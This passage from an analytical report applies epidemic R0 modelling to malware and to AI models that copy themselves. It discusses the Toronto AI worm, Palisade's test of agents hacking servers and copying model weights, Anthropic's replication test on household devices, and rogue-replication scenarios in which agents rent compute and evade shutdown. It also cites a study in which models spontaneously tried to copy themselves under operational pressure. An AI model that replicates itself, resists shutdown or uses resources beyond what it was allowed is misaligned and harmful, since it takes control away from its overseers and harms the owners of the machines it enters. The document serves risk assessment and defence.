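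Part of the disagreement is about what limits a dangerous worm. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, argue that the main bottleneck for data-destroying worms like WannaCry is a rare kind of exploit that works on very widely used software without any action by the user. The Toronto worm had no such exploit for most targets. It relied on known flaws and careless settings, which vary from machine to machine. An exploit for common software makes a huge population susceptible at once, and a worm can use it within seconds. The Toronto approach needs hours or days per machine but doesn't depend on any one flaw. How far it would spread depends on how common such weaknesses are in real networks, which the test couldn't measure because every machine in it had one.

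Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, told AFP in October that human attackers rarely bother with a coffee shop's computer or an old laptop in a basement, but an automated worm could use them to reach more valuable machines (eNCA, *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop*, 2026). This is one reason to expect plenty of targets. Papernot also stressed that a human has to launch the worm, so in the model's terms the first infection is still a seed. The worm could persist on neglected machines for years, as Conficker did. Few of them have a suitable GPU, though, so most could not pass the worm on without infected GPU machines elsewhere or computing power from the attacker.

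## AI models that copy themselves to servers and household devices

Copies of the Toronto worm sent their queries to GPUs outside the test network, so the language model never had to move in those runs. In two other 2026 studies, researchers tested whether a language model can move between machines. A copy that brings its own model doesn't depend on other infected machines, but its files are far larger than those of ordinary malware, and it needs more computing power.

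### From server to server

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, report more than 1,000 runs of a self-replication test at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities. In each run, an AI agent on one GPU server had to break into another through a flaw in a website, find a login, copy across a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and get the new copy to answer queries. The agent got one set of instructions at the start and no human help after that.

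| Model running the agent | Model it copied | Success, refusals left out | Success, refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |

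The headline rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. This is reasonable when measuring ability, because an attacker can get around refusals by rewording the instructions or retraining a downloadable model. The exclusion matters most for GPT-5.4, which refused in more than half of its runs.

The targets were easy. Each had a single simple flaw and no defences such as intrusion detection. Each also stored a login where the agent could find it after breaking in, which real websites rarely do. The instructions named the target, so no agent had to search for one.

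The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 does not directly affect R0, because the agent had no access to Opus's weights and installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. If the two models are treated as separate host classes, Opus infects machines with Qwen, but Qwen never produces another Opus, so R0 depends only on how well Qwen copies itself. A strong model that runs only on its developer's servers could still start many infections until the developer cut off access.

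### How many attempts a copy needs

R0 for a model that copies itself is the number of new targets each copy attacks before removal, multiplied by its success rate per attempt. For R0 to exceed 1, a copy must attack more than three targets if its success rate is 33%, or about seventeen if it is 6%.

The lower rate may be more realistic. A success in the table means only that the new copy answered queries, and in most runs the test software then launched it against the next target. In a stricter version of the test, the agent had to launch the new copy itself and succeeded in 3 of 48 runs (6%) across two of the Qwen models. With so few successes, the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 17%, so the break-even point could be anywhere from six to nearly fifty targets.

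Air and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to be finding GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable. Time would probably be less of a limit, since each copy took 30 to 60 minutes and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, enough for 240 attempts at one an hour. If only one vulnerable server in a hundred had a suitable GPU, a copy that needed three such servers would have to try about 300. At an hour each, that would take twelve and a half days, though the copy could save time by moving on as soon as it found no GPU.

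The model also assumes that a new copy spreads as well as the one that made it. To test this, the Palisade team launched further attacks from successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B, with each attack aimed at a website with a different flaw. The success rate fell from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. The decline occurred after the break-in. The share of runs that gained full control rose from 64% to 94% and then 96%, but the share of those runs that went on to produce a working copy fell from 30% to 9% and then 7%.

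The weights were the same throughout, so the drop may come from how each copy set up its server. The refusal rate went from 62% to zero and then to 78%, so the instructions may also have differed. Air and colleagues conclude that copies mostly kept their ability to spread. That is true of breaking in, but the figures for copying make it harder to justify using one R0 for every generation.

In the best-known run, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a server in Canada to one in the United States, then to one in Finland, and then to one in India. The three copies took 2 hours 41 minutes in total, and nobody intervened. If each step had a 33% chance of success, only about one chain in 27 would get that far. The team had given each server the address of only one target, so no copy could produce more than one other. The run is good evidence that a copy can copy itself, but it can't show whether the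 number of copies would grow.

Success rates rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6, released nine months later. Many attempts failed because file transfers timed out or agents ran out of working memory. Better software around the model could reduce these failures.

### Household devices, real and emulated

Few household devices have a GPU that could run these models. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, looked at whether smaller models could copy themselves without one. Their study for the AI company Anthropic, published on October 12, had three main tests.

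| Test | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model | 15 real Android TV boxes | A model with 26 billion parameters ran, slowly |
| Setting up unfamiliar hardware | Nine types of hardware | A model with 9 billion parameters succeeded on eight |
| Spreading | Eight cloud computers emulating Android devices | GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials |

The test on real devices involved no spreading. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, Anthropic bought the boxes for about $55 each and divided Google's Gemma 4 model among them because none had enough memory to hold it all. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, or roughly 17 words a minute.

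According to Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), the 9-billion-parameter model installed a different model, Llama 3.1-8B, rather than itself. As with Opus and Qwen, the spread would continue only if the installed model could do the same job. Red Code does not say whether the nine types were physical devices.

The spreading test used emulated devices. GLM-5.2, a large model that anyone can download, was too big to run on them, so it directed the copying from a separate server (The Dispute Index, *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics*, 2026). Switching off that server would have stopped the spread. Zhou and Freeman's warning that a replicator on household devices would have no central point to shut off applies to a future version, not the one they tested.

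Nolan quotes Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, objecting that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". Anthropic's software launched the agents and told them to spread, and the target devices required no login. Most of Kimwolf's TV boxes also required no login, so that part of the setup is fairly realistic, although home routers made the boxes harder to reach. The instruction to spread is relevant to who would start an outbreak but does not affect R0. The separate server is a more serious limitation, because the experiment did not show that anything on the eight devices could infect a ninth.

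### The forecast for the end of 2026

Anthropic forecasts that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, one with 30 billion parameters or fewer should match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026, and small replicators that carry their own weights may be possible soon after. The Dispute Index notes that Zhou and Freeman call the date a rough estimate. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) left out the condition and reported that small models might replicate autonomously by the end of the year.

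As of early December, the forecast period has a few weeks left. On November 13, Noude (2026), in *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules*, still called the danger theoretical and mentioned no small model that had caught up. Even if a small model does catch up, it will have passed a test in which the devices needed no login. It would still have to do the same task while running on household hardware at a few words a minute.

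Speed matters because a copy can be removed before it makes another. Red Code reports preparation times of 28 to 51 hours with the 9-billion-parameter model and 71 to 150 hours with the 26-billion-parameter one. If each copy takes that long to make one more and owners remove none, the number of copies doubles every one to six days, which fits Zhou and Freeman's estimate of "a doubling time of days". But half of the Mirai infections among unwarned customers in the European provider's experiment ended within 66 hours. At that rate, most copies of the larger model would be removed before making another. Quarantined customers got rid of Mirai in a median of 26 hours, which is shorter than the smaller model's fastest preparation time. These comparisons may overstate how quickly AI models would be removed, because a reboot removes Mirai but might not remove a model saved on a TV box.

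A small model may also get better at spreading over successive generations, whereas ordinary malware improves only when somebody updates it. When the models left notes for later copies, their success at the set-up task rose from about 45% in the first generation to as high as 84% in later ones. A transmission rate measured in the first generation could therefore be nearly half too low for later generations, although in Palisade's chain it would have been too high.

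### Gigabytes over a home connection

A traditional worm can be smaller than a photograph, while the weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes. Palisade's servers could transfer that much within an hour, which requires at least 260 megabits per second. Many home connections are far slower, especially for uploads. The table assumes an upload speed of 20 megabits per second and a download speed of 100. It also assumes that the two smaller models are compressed to half a byte per parameter.

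| What is copied | Size | Upload from another home | Download from a public site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary worm | 1 megabyte | 0.4 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| 9-billion-parameter model | 4.5 gigabytes | 30 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 26-billion-parameter model | 13 gigabytes | 1.4 hours | 17 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 119 gigabytes | 13 hours | 2.6 hours |

An infected home that uploaded the largest model continuously could make fewer than two copies a day, however many vulnerable machines it found. The transfer also delays each new copy's first attack, so the outbreak grows more slowly than one with the same R0 but faster transfers. For the small models, though, the transfer takes up only a small part of a process that lasts a day or more.

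Large transfers may also reveal the infection, as O'Reilly said of the Toronto worm. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* make the same point about monitored company networks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, says internet providers could spot big files passing between household devices that don't normally communicate. Detecting infections this way would raise the removal rate.

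How well this works depends on where the weights come from. Air and colleagues point out that large model transfers are routine among machines used for AI work. In a minority of their runs, the agent, without being told to, downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, instead of copying them from the infected server. A TV box downloading a few gigabytes looks much like one streaming a film. Hugging Face could block such downloads if it recognised them, but copies could still pass the files on directly.

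### Fifteen boxes for one copy

When a model is too large for one device, the unit that reproduces is a group of devices, here called a cluster. Each of Anthropic's fifteen TV boxes held two of the model's layers, and every token had to pass through all fifteen in turn, so fourteen boxes would have produced no output. Few homes have fifteen TV boxes, so a cluster would probably span many homes and send data between them over the internet for each token.

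In an invented example, each box stays infected for five days on average, and boxes drop out independently at a constant rate. A cluster that needs all fifteen of its boxes stops working when it loses the first one, after an average of eight hours. Each spare box extends that time, but by less than the one before.

| Infected boxes at the start | Average time until fewer than 15 remain |
|---|---|
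| 15 | 8 hours |
| 20 | 42 hours |
| 30 | 89 hours |

Even the cluster of thirty would often fail before finishing a job that takes 71 to 150 hours. To last, it has to keep replacing the boxes it loses. If a copy needs n boxes, captures b new ones per day and keeps each for L days on average, then

$$R_0 = \frac{bL}{n}$$

because the n boxes share the credit for each new infection. With fifteen boxes per copy and five days per box, the cluster must capture more than three boxes a day to exceed 1. A model that ran on a single box would need to capture only one every five days. Shrinking the model therefore makes spread easier even if the smaller model is no better at breaking in.

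The formula holds only once there are enough boxes for a working cluster. A group of five can't run the model, so it infects no other boxes and dies out however high R0 would be for a larger group. This is a strong Allee effect, like the one Crawley and Tanaka describe for agents that pool their work. Somebody would have to start the outbreak with at least fifteen boxes, and preferably many more, or run the model elsewhere until it had captured enough boxes. A defender who cleaned a few boxes in each cluster could stop every cluster, provided the clusters couldn't merge or find replacements in time.

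### Renting computers instead of stealing them

An AI system could also get computers without breaking into any, so its spread would not depend on vulnerable machines. In 2024 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, introduced the "rogue replication" threat model, in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. The argument at the time was that an agent with money might buy graphics cards or rent cloud servers, since many sellers ask little about their customers.

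Growth would depend on income. The smaller Qwen models run on a server that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, according to Air and colleagues. Suppose a copy pays $1.50 an hour in rent and earns $2, and a new server requires a day's rent of $36 in advance. The copy saves enough for another server in 72 hours, so R0 exceeds 1 if copies last more than three days on average. A copy that earned only $1.40 an hour would run out of money, however skilled it was at setting up servers. Removal would also work differently, because a rental company that recognised the customer could close all of that customer's accounts at once.

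Later evidence mostly concerns other parts of the scenario. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, which tests whether models can obtain resources, steal weights, install them on new machines and stay there. They found that five leading models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but succeeded at many of the separate parts. Palisade's runs then combined breaking in, copying and restarting in one process. Neither those runs nor Anthropic's three main tests required a model to earn or spend money, so the evidence that models can spread to machines they break into is now much stronger than the evidence that they can spread to machines they rent.

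The household study suggests why an agent with money might prefer to rent computing power. Stanciuc reports that a network the size of Kimwolf, with over two million devices, would have about as much computing power as 40 Nvidia H100 chips. At the rental prices that Air and colleagues give for H100s, this much costs $100 to $160 an hour. Stolen boxes are therefore a poor way to get computing power in bulk. However, they could hold over 130,000 slow copies, at fifteen boxes each, and no single company could switch them all off.

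Over the same period, however, AI companies gave autonomous replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic at first treated it as a reason for stricter safeguards, reduced it in 2024 to a trigger for further checks, and had dropped it from its thresholds by 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a model's release.

### Who would start it

One expert quoted by Live Science considers human attackers a more immediate worry than AI systems "roaming the internet" on their own. The tests are consistent with this, since people told the agents what to do in both studies. Air and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even as success rates on tests of the ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. But they also cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which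 over half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they had access to a Kubernetes cluster and faced operational pressures.

A rogue AI would have to obtain or rebuild its own weights before it could spread, and the most capable models may need special equipment. A person, by contrast, can download a model, pick its targets and pay for the first server.

Human attackers also don't need R0 to exceed 1, because they can keep starting new infections. At an R0 of 0.9, someone who launched the worm on 100 servers could expect about 1,000 infections in total and could then launch it again. An AI that escaped once, with nobody to relaunch it, would need an R0 above 1 to last.

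## How well multi-class models fit these cases

To work out whether R0 exceeds 1 for malware that crosses between kinds of machine, a modeller needs transmission and removal rates for each kind. Published models include parameters for these rates, but modellers have nearly always assumed their values.

### Published models

The model with the best data behind it has only one host class. Chernikova and colleagues fitted it to 15 recordings of WannaCry spreading among 51 virtual Windows machines. The recordings differed in how many scans each infected machine ran at once and how long it paused between them. R0 is the transmission rate β divided by the removal rate μ:

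$$R_0 = \frac{\beta}{\mu}$$

On a score that penalises extra parameters, the model fitted better than three standard ones in 14 of the 15 recordings.

A close fit to the curve did not determine the rates, because each recording contained only five to ten infected machines. Dividing the published mean transmission rate by the mean removal rate gives a rough R0 for each recording. These values range from 0.35 to 1.6, with six below 1, even though every recording used the same worm on the same kind of machine. The values also don't rise consistently with scanning intensity. R0 is about 1.6 for one scan at a time with ten-second pauses, and about 0.7 for four at a time with half-second pauses. For some recordings, Chernikova and colleagues found that raising both rates together fitted about as well as lowering both, which is the same problem that the Conficker modellers could not overcome. Chernikova's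 team suggests recording more than the number of infected machines.

Their removal rate reflects how long machines kept scanning, because they count a machine as recovered once it stops attacking others. They describe no clean-up during the recordings, so the rate may have little to do with how fast an owner would clean a machine.

Models with several kinds of device are supported by even less data. Chernikova and colleagues reviewed two, neither of which had been tested against a real outbreak. One includes removable drives, and the other includes carriers, such as iPhones that pass on Android malware without being affected by it.

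A later example is Wang, Xue and Xue (2023), in *Dynamic analysis and optimal control of worm propagation model*. Its classes are computers and USB drives, and infection passes only between the two. In simplified notation,

$$R_0 = \sqrt{\frac{b_1 S_C f_C}{m_D} \times \frac{b_2 S_D f_D}{m_C}}$$

Here $b_1$ is the rate at which drives infect computers, and $b_2$ is the rate at which computers infect drives. $S_C$ and $S_D$ are the numbers of clean computers and drives, $f_C$ and $f_D$ are the shares of newly infected computers and drives that become infectious, and $m_C$ and $m_D$ are the removal rates. This is the carrier formula with an added delay, during which some computers and drives lose the worm before they can pass it on.

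Wang and colleagues took their parameter values from earlier papers and fitted none to an outbreak. In the simulation where the worm persists, computers stay infectious for about 16 time units and drives for about 10. PlugX suggests that drives stay infectious longer than computers. The model could easily represent this, but the published simulation doesn't cover it.

Hossain, Calboreanu and Wilson (2026), in *GTI-mSEMP Framework*, divide a sensor network into gateways, routing machines and peripheral devices. An attacker and a defender each split a budget among these tiers, and the infection and recovery rates depend on how they split it. For one tier,

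$$R_0 = \frac{p \rho S \lambda}{(\lambda+\sigma)(\gamma+\sigma)}$$

where p is the chance of infection, ρ the density of machines, S the number of clean ones, λ the rate at which exposed machines become infectious, γ the recovery rate and σ the rate of hardware failure. All the values are assumed.

Hossain and colleagues describe malware moving from tier to tier, but their equations contain infection only within a tier, which is surprising for a multi-class model. All the between-class entries of the matrix are zero, so R0 for the whole network is the largest of the three tiers' values. In two of the scenarios, the attacker allocates no resources to peripheral devices, so the formula for p gives those devices no chance of infection even if every gateway is infected.

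Models of linked networks handle a different kind of variety. Rozan, Simoy and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Epidemics on Multiplex Networks*, treat a disease that spreads through two sets of contacts, such as households and workplaces, among the same people. There is one host class with two routes, and

$$R_0 = \frac{\tau + \sqrt{\tau^2 - 4\Delta}}{2}$$

where τ is the sum of the R0 values that the two networks would have separately, and Δ is a correction that is small when people have similar numbers of contacts. They checked the formula against simulations and did not fit it to an outbreak.

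This matters for a worm like Stuxnet, which could leave the same office computer by the local network or by USB drive. Suppose each route has an R0 of 0.6 and machines have an average of ten contacts per route, varying at random. If every machine uses both routes, R0 is about 1.14 and the worm can sustain itself. If half the machines used one route and half the other, with no crossing, R0 would stay at 0.6. A modeller who treats routes as host classes could therefore miss an outbreak, and one who merges classes that rarely meet could predict an outbreak that does not happen.

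### The cases side by side

The table shows how much of a multi-class model could be filled in with data from each case. "No measurement" means nobody has published a usable figure. A loop is a set of links through which infection can return to the class it came from.

| Case | Host classes | Links | Fastest measured growth | Measured removal by class | Who made the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
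| Stuxnet | Computers, USB drives, project files, controllers | Loop; controllers a dead end | Doubling about weekly (rough) | No measurement | Program; people carried drives and files |
| Conficker | Computers, USB drives | Loop | No measurement | No measurement (infected computers fell 37% a year, net of new infections) | Program; people carried drives |
| PlugX | Computers, USB drives | Loop | No measurement | No measurement | Program; people carried and opened drives |
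| Mirai | Cameras and recorders, routers | Loop | Doubling in 75 minutes to 7.8 hours | Still infected after 14 days: about half of cameras and recorders, a fifth of routers and storage drives | Program; people added new targets |
| Hajime | Devices with different processors | Loop | 65% in one hour | No measurement by class (median for all: 5.6 hours) | Program, after its operator released a new attack |
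| Kimwolf | Proxy services, TV boxes | One-way | No measurement | No measurement | Operators, using loaders |
| TeamTNT, TeamPCP, PCPJack | Servers, clusters, cloud accounts | Servers to accounts; no documented automatic return | No measurement | Clusters: 37 and 42 days (two connections). Servers and accounts: no measurement | Program between servers; people into accounts |
| Shai-Hulud 2.0 | Packages, developers' machines, build servers | Loop | No measurement | Packages: about 5 to 11 hours. Machines: no measurement | Program |
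| LiteLLM | Packages, machines, clusters | One-way | No measurement | Packages: 46 minutes to 3 hours. Machines and clusters: no measurement | People published; program infected machines |
| Toronto worm | Linux, GPU, Windows, small devices | Loop | 3.3 machines a day, in a straight line | No measurement | Program |
| Palisade's test | GPU servers | Chain within one class | Three copies in 2 hours 41 minutes | No measurement | Program; people supplied addresses |
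| Anthropic's spreading test | Control server, emulated devices | One-way | No measurement | No measurement | Program on the control server |

No case provides a complete matrix, and only Mirai has figures for both growth and removal by class. Its growth figure covers the whole internet, but its removal figures come from a few dozen customers of one European provider, and the difference in removal between device types could be due to chance.

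The table leaves out the lifetimes of stolen keys because most of the evidence comes from keys that owners exposed by accident. That evidence is still better than the evidence for almost any kind of machine.

### One-way bridges and settled mixes

No case contradicts the prediction that a one-way bridge cannot sustain spread. The end of Shai-Hulud 2.0 comes closest to a test. Nobody saw the malware poison a new package after the first day, and its remaining runs almost stopped once a clean version replaced the editor extension that had caused most of them. The LiteLLM case also fits the prediction, since nobody has reported its malware poisoning further packages.

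Kimwolf can't be used to test the prediction because its operators kept adding TV boxes. Neither can Conficker or PlugX, because infected drives can reintroduce the infection. Nobody could rule out newly seeded infections in the attacks with active operators, so the lack of a contradicting case is modest support for the prediction.

Almost all the evidence that the mix of infected device classes settles comes from Mirai, and it is weak. The mix shifted when operators added passwords or attacks, which the model allows. It was stable at other times, but that may only mean that Mirai had run out of new devices to infect.

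Hajime's operator changed the worm's mix of infected devices overnight by releasing one new attack, which would have made a model with a fixed mix inaccurate. Such a model can describe how the worm spreads between releases, but it can't predict which kinds of device the next release will attack.

The mix can also drift when a worm uses up the easy targets and keeps retrying the hard ones, as the Toronto worm's copies did. With only 33 machines, that outbreak had hardly any early phase in which a mix could settle. Stuxnet's published trees don't label machines by class, and the only figure for Shai-Hulud 2.0 covers the whole outbreak, so neither can be used to test this prediction.

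### Constant rates

The prediction that an infection's chance of removal stays constant as it ages fits these cases worst. Conficker's steady decline gives it some support, although that decline was the net effect of removal and reinfection. Wherever researchers followed individual infections or keys, as with Mirai and Hajime, the chance of removal changed with age.

Adding host classes can repair this kind of failure. For example, the owners of 1,175 exposed website keys received a warning. After two weeks 865 of the keys still worked, and after 172 days 660 did. If one group of owners revokes 0.17% of its remaining keys a day throughout, and another group finishes within the two weeks, the slow group must have held about 886 keys at the start, or three-quarters of the total. A model with these two classes, each with its own rate, reproduces both counts. However, nobody can tell in advance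 which class a key belongs to, because nothing about it indicates how quickly its owner will act.

A split into fast and slow groups doesn't help with registries that delete nearly all poisoned packages at once, with Stuxnet's cap on infections per drive, or with PCPJack's single search of each internal network.

Transmission rates also change over time. A worm's makers can add an attack overnight, as Hajime's did, and defenders can block one almost as fast. Two of the published models above let rates vary, but the modellers chose how. Wang and colleagues slow infection as infected machines become common, and Hossain and colleagues tie it to budgets. They could test either choice against data on a real worm.

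### Shared resources, operators and rivals

Infected machines act independently only if they share no resource that can run short. Mirai's machines shared a loader, PCPcat's got their targets from its control server, and the Toronto copies shared a pool of GPUs and a list of passwords. In each case, doubling the number of infected machines might not have doubled the rate of infection.

Each column of an ordinary next-generation matrix assumes that a machine infects others at a rate that doesn't depend on which machines are already infected. The Toronto worm breaks this assumption by design, but the size of the effect is unknown because Guan and colleagues ran the language model outside the test network. A model for this worm should count infected GPU machines separately and let them limit what the other classes can do, which an ordinary next-generation matrix can't express.

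Shai-Hulud 2.0 is the case most likely to support independence, because it had no control server and each infected machine published packages with whatever keys it found there. But nobody has released enough data on the early links between machines and packages to check whether new infections rose in proportion to existing ones.

Operators also infect some machines by hand. A model can include these infections, called seeds, as a steady inflow separate from the matrix, but fitting it requires knowing which infections they are. Among the real outbreaks, only Stuxnet left logs that let analysts identify many seeds. For the cloud worms and most package worms, an analyst who counted every infection as spread by the worm itself would wrongly predict that arresting the operator would make no difference.

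R0 describes spread among machines that are nearly all clean, so it is a poor guide where rival malware has already infected most of them. Data from decoy servers suggest that 95% to 99% of open Docker servers are infected at any moment. A new worm that couldn't remove its rivals could infect only the remaining 1% to 5%. Even if each copy could infect ten servers in a clean population, it would infect only 0.1 to 0.5 on average in this one, and the worm would die out. If the worm can remove rivals, its growth depends on which ones it meets, so a model needs to include each rival as well as each class of machine.

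According to Wang and colleagues, a 2015 model by Ma and colleagues had a benign worm compete with a malicious one among computers and removable devices, and in simulations the benign worm could suppress the malicious one. Hajime's author claimed to be doing something similar, but the published counts don't show how many devices Hajime kept from Mirai.

### A three-class example

Combining numbers from several cases in one matrix shows which gaps matter. The matrix has three classes: household devices, cloud servers without a GPU, and GPU machines. The numbers come from different malware attacking different targets, so the matrix doesn't describe any real worm.

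Each cell gives a middle value, with a range in brackets.

| | From one household device | From one cloud server | From one GPU machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household devices infected | 1.7 (0.9–3.1), partly measured | 0.1 (0–1), guessed | 0.1 (0–1), guessed |
| Cloud servers infected | 0.1 (0–1), guessed | 0.3 (0.1–1), guessed | 0.1 (0–1), guessed |
| GPU machines infected | 0.1 (0–1), guessed | 0.1 (0–1), guessed | 0.45 (0.06–3.3), partly measured |

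The household range runs from 0.9 for later Mirai variants to 3.1 for early Mirai. Griffioen concluded that the later variants would die out without their operators, which puts their value below 1, but 0.9 is a guess. The 3.1 assumes a doubling time of 7.8 hours and an infectious period of one day. A longer infectious period would raise it considerably.

The range for GPU machines is the success rate that Air and colleagues measured when Qwen models copied themselves, 6% to 33%, multiplied by the number of vulnerable GPU servers attacked before removal. That number, one to ten, is a guess. The cloud entry is also a guess, because the 40-day infections seen in two clusters don't show how many other servers each one infected. None of the cases records any household device infecting a cloud server, or the reverse.

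With the middle values, R0 is about 1.72. The next table changes one entry at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Entry changed | R0 at its lowest value | R0 at its highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Household device to household device | 0.94 | 3.11 |
| GPU machine to GPU machine | 1.71 | 3.31 |
| Cloud server to cloud server | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| Any one between-class entry | 1.71–1.72 | 1.72–1.79 |

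R0 depends most on the entry for spread among household devices, the only one that can bring R0 below 1 when changed alone. Each between-class entry seems to have little effect by itself because infection must cross in both directions to form a loop. If all six were 1, R0 would be about 2.96, so a worm that crossed easily between every pair of classes would be much more dangerous than the table suggests.

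The answer changes for an AI replicator that needs a GPU for every working copy. It might copy its files to a camera or an ordinary server, but those machines couldn't run the model, so they would infect nothing. The first two columns of the matrix therefore become zero, and R0 equals the GPU-to-GPU entry, which ranges from 0.06 to 3.3. The best-measured part of the malware matrix no longer affects R0.

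Most of the remaining uncertainty in R0 comes from the guessed number of reachable servers. The guesses differ by a factor of ten, and the true number could lie outside that range, while the measured success rates differ by a factor of about five and a half. A survey of how many GPU servers a typical infected server could attack would therefore narrow the estimate of R0 more than another round of copying tests. If small models come to run usefully on household devices, the first column would have entries again and Mirai's numbers would matter more.

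### What carries over to AI replicators

The lifetime of a stolen key should carry over best to AI agents. It depends on whether the owner notices the theft and fears that replacing the key will break something, and neither depends much on whether the thief is a person, a script or an AI. How soon a thief uses a key should carry over less well. TeamTNT's operators had not used the decoy keys by the time Cado stopped watching, but an AI agent could try each key as soon as it found it. A program would then make a crossing that the comparison table attributes to people.

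Clean-up times by class of device are a reasonable starting point too, because people reboot routers and neglect office cameras whatever is running on them. But the clean-up times from Mirai may be too short for an AI model that survives a reboot. They may be too long for rented GPU servers, because an owner is likely to notice a large bill or a slow machine. Clean-up by the authorities could be slow if copies cross borders. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports Palisade's view that a replicator with copies in several countries would be a "jurisdictional nightmare" to shut down. The PlugX case supports that worry, since only ten countries had carried out clean-ups more than a year after Sekoia took over the address.

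Transmission rates for ordinary worms are a poor guide to those for AI replicators. The number of machines susceptible to an ordinary worm usually shrinks as owners install patches, but the number susceptible to an AI replicator may grow, because it could exploit newly published flaws. Guan and colleagues expect a worm like theirs to do so within hours of a flaw's publication.

Speed doesn't carry over either, because a replicator may have to move large files and has to reason about how to break into each target. Guan and colleagues expect this reasoning to get faster as hardware and models become more efficient, so even the Toronto worm's speed may soon be out of date.

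A more basic objection to using malware as a guide is that every rate in the comparison table reflects a particular contest between attackers and defenders, and an AI replicator might change how both sides behave. Malware doesn't usually react when somebody cleans a machine, but the design of the agent in the Toronto tests allows surviving copies to retake cleaned machines. The agent also rewrote its own code several times after failing to break into a machine or copy itself. Internet providers could ignore Conficker for years because it looked harmless, but they probably wouldn't ignore an AI copying itself across their networks. The attacker's adaptations would raise R0 and the defenders' response would lower it, and the malware record can't show which effect would be larger.

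The record is also biased towards worms that spread, because those that die out after a few machines rarely leave enough data for a paper. Ranges drawn from famous outbreaks are therefore probably too high for a typical attempt, whether by a human or an AI.

These are good reasons not to take a transmission rate, or any R0, from malware. They also make the clean-up times less reliable for machines whose owners would notice something unusual. They affect the figures for neglected devices and forgotten keys much less. Removal there is slow because nobody is paying attention, and it would stay slow unless a replicator made itself conspicuous.

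The model by Hossain and colleagues comes closest of the published models to meeting the objection, because its rates change with what the attacker and defender do. But its coefficients for these effects are invented, and the recorded outbreaks couldn't supply them for an attacker that adapts by itself. Measuring them would take tests in which somebody removes copies while the replicator is still running. Neither the Toronto team nor Palisade has reported doing this in its main runs.
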